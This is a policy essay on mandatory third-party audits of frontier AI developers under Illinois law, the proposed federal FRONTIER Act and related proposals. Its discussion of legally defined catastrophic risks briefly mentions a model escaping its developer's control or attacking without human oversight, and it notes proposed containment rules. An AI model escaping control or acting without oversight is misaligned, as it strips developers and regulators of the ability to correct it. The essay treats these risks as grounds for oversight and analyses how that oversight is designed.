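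Employers in New York could avoid Local Law 144 by saying that they did not rely heavily on their hiring software. Illinois's audit requirement depends on a developer's revenue, which will be harder to dispute. But a developer with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue would not need an audit in Illinois, however capable its model.

Each covered developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

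- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

These are mostly third-party harms, which market pressure does little to prevent. But if criminals used an AI assistant to write malware and attacked hospitals with it themselves, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list, so it would cover this case if the model's help was not publicly available.

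From January 2028, an auditor must check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, including whether it followed its own framework and published the required report with each new model. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework.

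The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a developer promised to withhold any model that scored above 80% on a test of knowledge useful for building biological weapons, the auditor would check that it ran the test and kept the promise, but would not have to ask whether 80% was too high. Breaking the framework can lead to a fine, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Illinois discourages this only mildly, by making developers publish a justification for any major change to their framework.

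### An auditor the developer hires

Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must show that it is competent and has experience employing or contracting frontier AI safety specialists, but it does not need a state licence. The Act does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor. It also does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, and a court might have to decide whether those count as a financial interest.

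The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive the same redacted copy, so a developer might be able to hide important evidence from both the public and the officials who enforce the law.

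Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Refusing an audit is a violation, but even a $3 million fine is only 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, including staff time, the company would save money by refusing it and paying the maximum fine for a single violation, though it might still comply to avoid bad publicity.

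The Illinois Act does not let the auditor or the state block a model's release, even after a bad audit. If a developer released a model in violation of its own framework, the Attorney General could then seek a fine. Victims cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws and could try to use a damning audit as evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits and licensed assessments

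The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit similar to Illinois's. The very largest developers would also have to hire an IVO, a licensed private verifier, to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed to be covered | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $50 million in three years | Over $5 billion in three years |
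| AI spending needed to be covered | None | $1 billion in three years | $10 billion in three years |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of the framework and other precautions |
| Who can carry it out | A competent firm with no financial interest | A competent firm with no financial interest | A licensed IVO |
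| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Every six months |
| Maximum fine for refusing | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The federal fines are a stronger deterrent because they grow every day. A developer that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which would limit how far a developer could weaken its own framework. The Under Secretary would also license the IVOs, and applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are good enough. The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations.

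IVOs would send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so officials would not depend on the developer to pass on bad news. A developer would have to give its IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It could impose reasonable security measures, but the IVO's report would have to describe any serious limits on access. The developer could redact the public version, and federal officials could challenge excessive redactions.

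The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

The IVO's task is to decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, the model is acceptable when

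*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose a model is expected to bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $4 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $40 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 2%, the expected harm is $80 billion and the model fails.

Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster accurately enough to choose between those estimates. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one. The definition also counts benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A model could pass because it greatly benefits its developer and customers, even if most of the risk falls on other people.

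King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This makes the bill more adaptable, but it leaves the Under Secretary with the hard job of deciding which methods are good enough.

### Checking the verifiers

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give an IVO a reason to report problems. Regulators in Bova and colleagues' model have a similar incentive, because they lose payments when they miss an unsafe company.

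As in that model, the incentive works only if the government discovers what an IVO missed. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. But it does not require the Under Secretary to recheck a fixed share of assessments, or to make the rechecks unannounced.

If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small organisation might refuse to assess a model that could lead to a billion-dollar lawsuit. But the immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness, which makes the threat of losing the licence more important.

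The developer gets no such immunity, so it still has a reason to go beyond what the IVO demands.

### How an assessment could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, an unfavourable assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then say whether it considered the response adequate. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, though the Under Secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

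If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An initial order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

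The power to stop a model would therefore belong to a politician rather than the auditor. This would give the decision more democratic authority, but the Secretary could ignore an IVO's warning. The bill would also make such an order the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious weakness would not justify an order unless the danger was imminent.

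### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's alternative

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company supports the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI could also gain from a single national rule. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets, along with similar laws in California and New York. The IVO requirement would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so if no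 organisation qualified, the country could have a national audit law without any licensed assessments.

Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026) that evaluators would not need a licence under this bill. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before going to court.

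Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and they are right on these two points. Without licensing, the government cannot revoke an evaluator's licence for being too lenient, and a dangerous model could do more harm while a court case is under way. But with licensing, an administration that wanted faster AI development could license only undemanding evaluators. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

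### Will Congress pass it?

The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

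The day before, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, had judged the window for passing AI legislation before the November elections "essentially shut". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want stricter rules but notes that President Trump could veto them. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and favours light regulation.

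### What a mandate changes and what it leaves alone

A mandate covers even careless companies that would rather not know what an auditor might find.

Outsiders can also spot a missing audit more easily than in New York, where employers did not have to say whether they used covered software. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with the state, so anyone can check whether a listed company has an audit report on its website when one is due. A developer that fails to register faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

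Making audits compulsory leaves the auditor just as dependent on the client. Gujarat's audits were already compulsory when auditors were writing false reports, and Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result would not have stopped them. The FRONTIER Act adds licences and government supervision, but neither it nor the Illinois measure has a regulator assign auditors or pay them from a common fund.

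Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has no standards as well established as those for financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's voluntary 2023 framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. The coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors to accounting firms that risk their reputations whenever they approve a client's books. That comparison is too reassuring, because credit-rating agencies also risked their reputations and still favoured their clients.

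The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains why better standards will be hard to write. An effective assessment has to measure what the assessor intends, but researchers often struggle to design tests that do. Assessors also have to anticipate how people will use or misuse a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Illinois avoids much of this difficulty by having auditors check whether a developer kept its promises. Assessments under the FRONTIER Act would face the difficulty directly, so they could reveal more but would be less certain.

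Neither measure immediately increases the number of people who can do the work. METR and Apollo Research have relevant experience but are small. Large accounting firms have more staff but would need to hire specialists whom AI companies also want. Guaranteed demand should draw more people into auditing. The FRONTIER Act would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many IVOs there are, their capacity and their independence.

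### California's published promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, defends California's approach as a way to learn before making stricter rules. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in a policy that does not work, but people may get hurt if they wait too long. SB 53 lets companies use their expertise to design precautions, requires them to disclose evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. The lessons can guide later laws.

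Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advise California to strengthen the system for evaluating AI, make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The law covers both companies.

Companies' disclosures need checking. For example, METR criticised the wording of Anthropic's August risk report after seeing the underlying data. A state official reading only the public report would have had no way to spot the problem.

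### Self-assessment and delay in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires checks before companies put high-risk AI systems on the market, but many companies can do the checks themselves. A vendor of hiring software, for example, assesses its own product against the law's requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, unless the company fully follows recognised standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing safety checks, which often involve an outside body. The company usually chooses and pays that body, as developers would in Illinois.

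These checks are stricter than Illinois's on timing, because a company must complete its assessment before it sells a high-risk system, while Illinois's yearly audit may come months after a release. But self-assessment lets the company judge its own system, and it has the most to gain from a favourable result.

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, but generally does not require them to hire an auditor. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These experts would not depend on the developer for future work, which solves a problem that the American measures leave open. However, such an evaluation happens only if the Commission decides to order one, so a developer could go years without it.

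The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because technical standards were not ready. In 2028, when Illinois will need competent auditors and workable criteria, American legislators may also have to decide whether to postpone requirements.

### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents object to the cost. An industry critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, who sponsors the bill with Rep. Jay Obernolte, replied in a statement quoted by Obernolte's office that it covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups.

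His reply is convincing about fees. A company just reaching the top spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $30 million assessment would add less than 1%. A developer at the lower threshold would spend about $333 million a year, so a $5 million audit would add 1.5%.

Delays and leaks could cost developers far more than the audit fees. If a developer had to fix a problem before releasing a model, it might lose customers to a foreign rival. Each outsider who sees its methods also increases the risk of theft. Developers can reduce that risk by making auditors work on site and limiting copying and note-taking, but those limits make it harder for auditors to check their conclusions later.

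Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs, and a few wealthy developers would provide most of the IVOs' income. Those companies would have much more reason than the public to track every detail of the rules. The bill offers some protection by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that break the audit rules, so states could still act if a federal official went easy on a developer. But they could not replace a weak national standard with a stronger one.

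Voluntary schemes have no better defence against capture, since a company can choose a certifier it likes. But capture can do more harm under a mandate, because a captured regulator can make every company buy the same worthless audit.

Another objection is that mandatory audits become box-ticking. Illinois is particularly exposed to this because a developer can keep every promise in a weak framework and get a favourable report. The auditor may still find that the developer broke a promise, which is useful, but the public could mistake a favourable report for evidence that the models are safe.

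Fathom argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their tests, while a detailed law would quickly become outdated. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes". For catastrophes, that accountability could come too late unless the government also tested the verifiers beforehand, for instance by checking whether they catch planted flaws.
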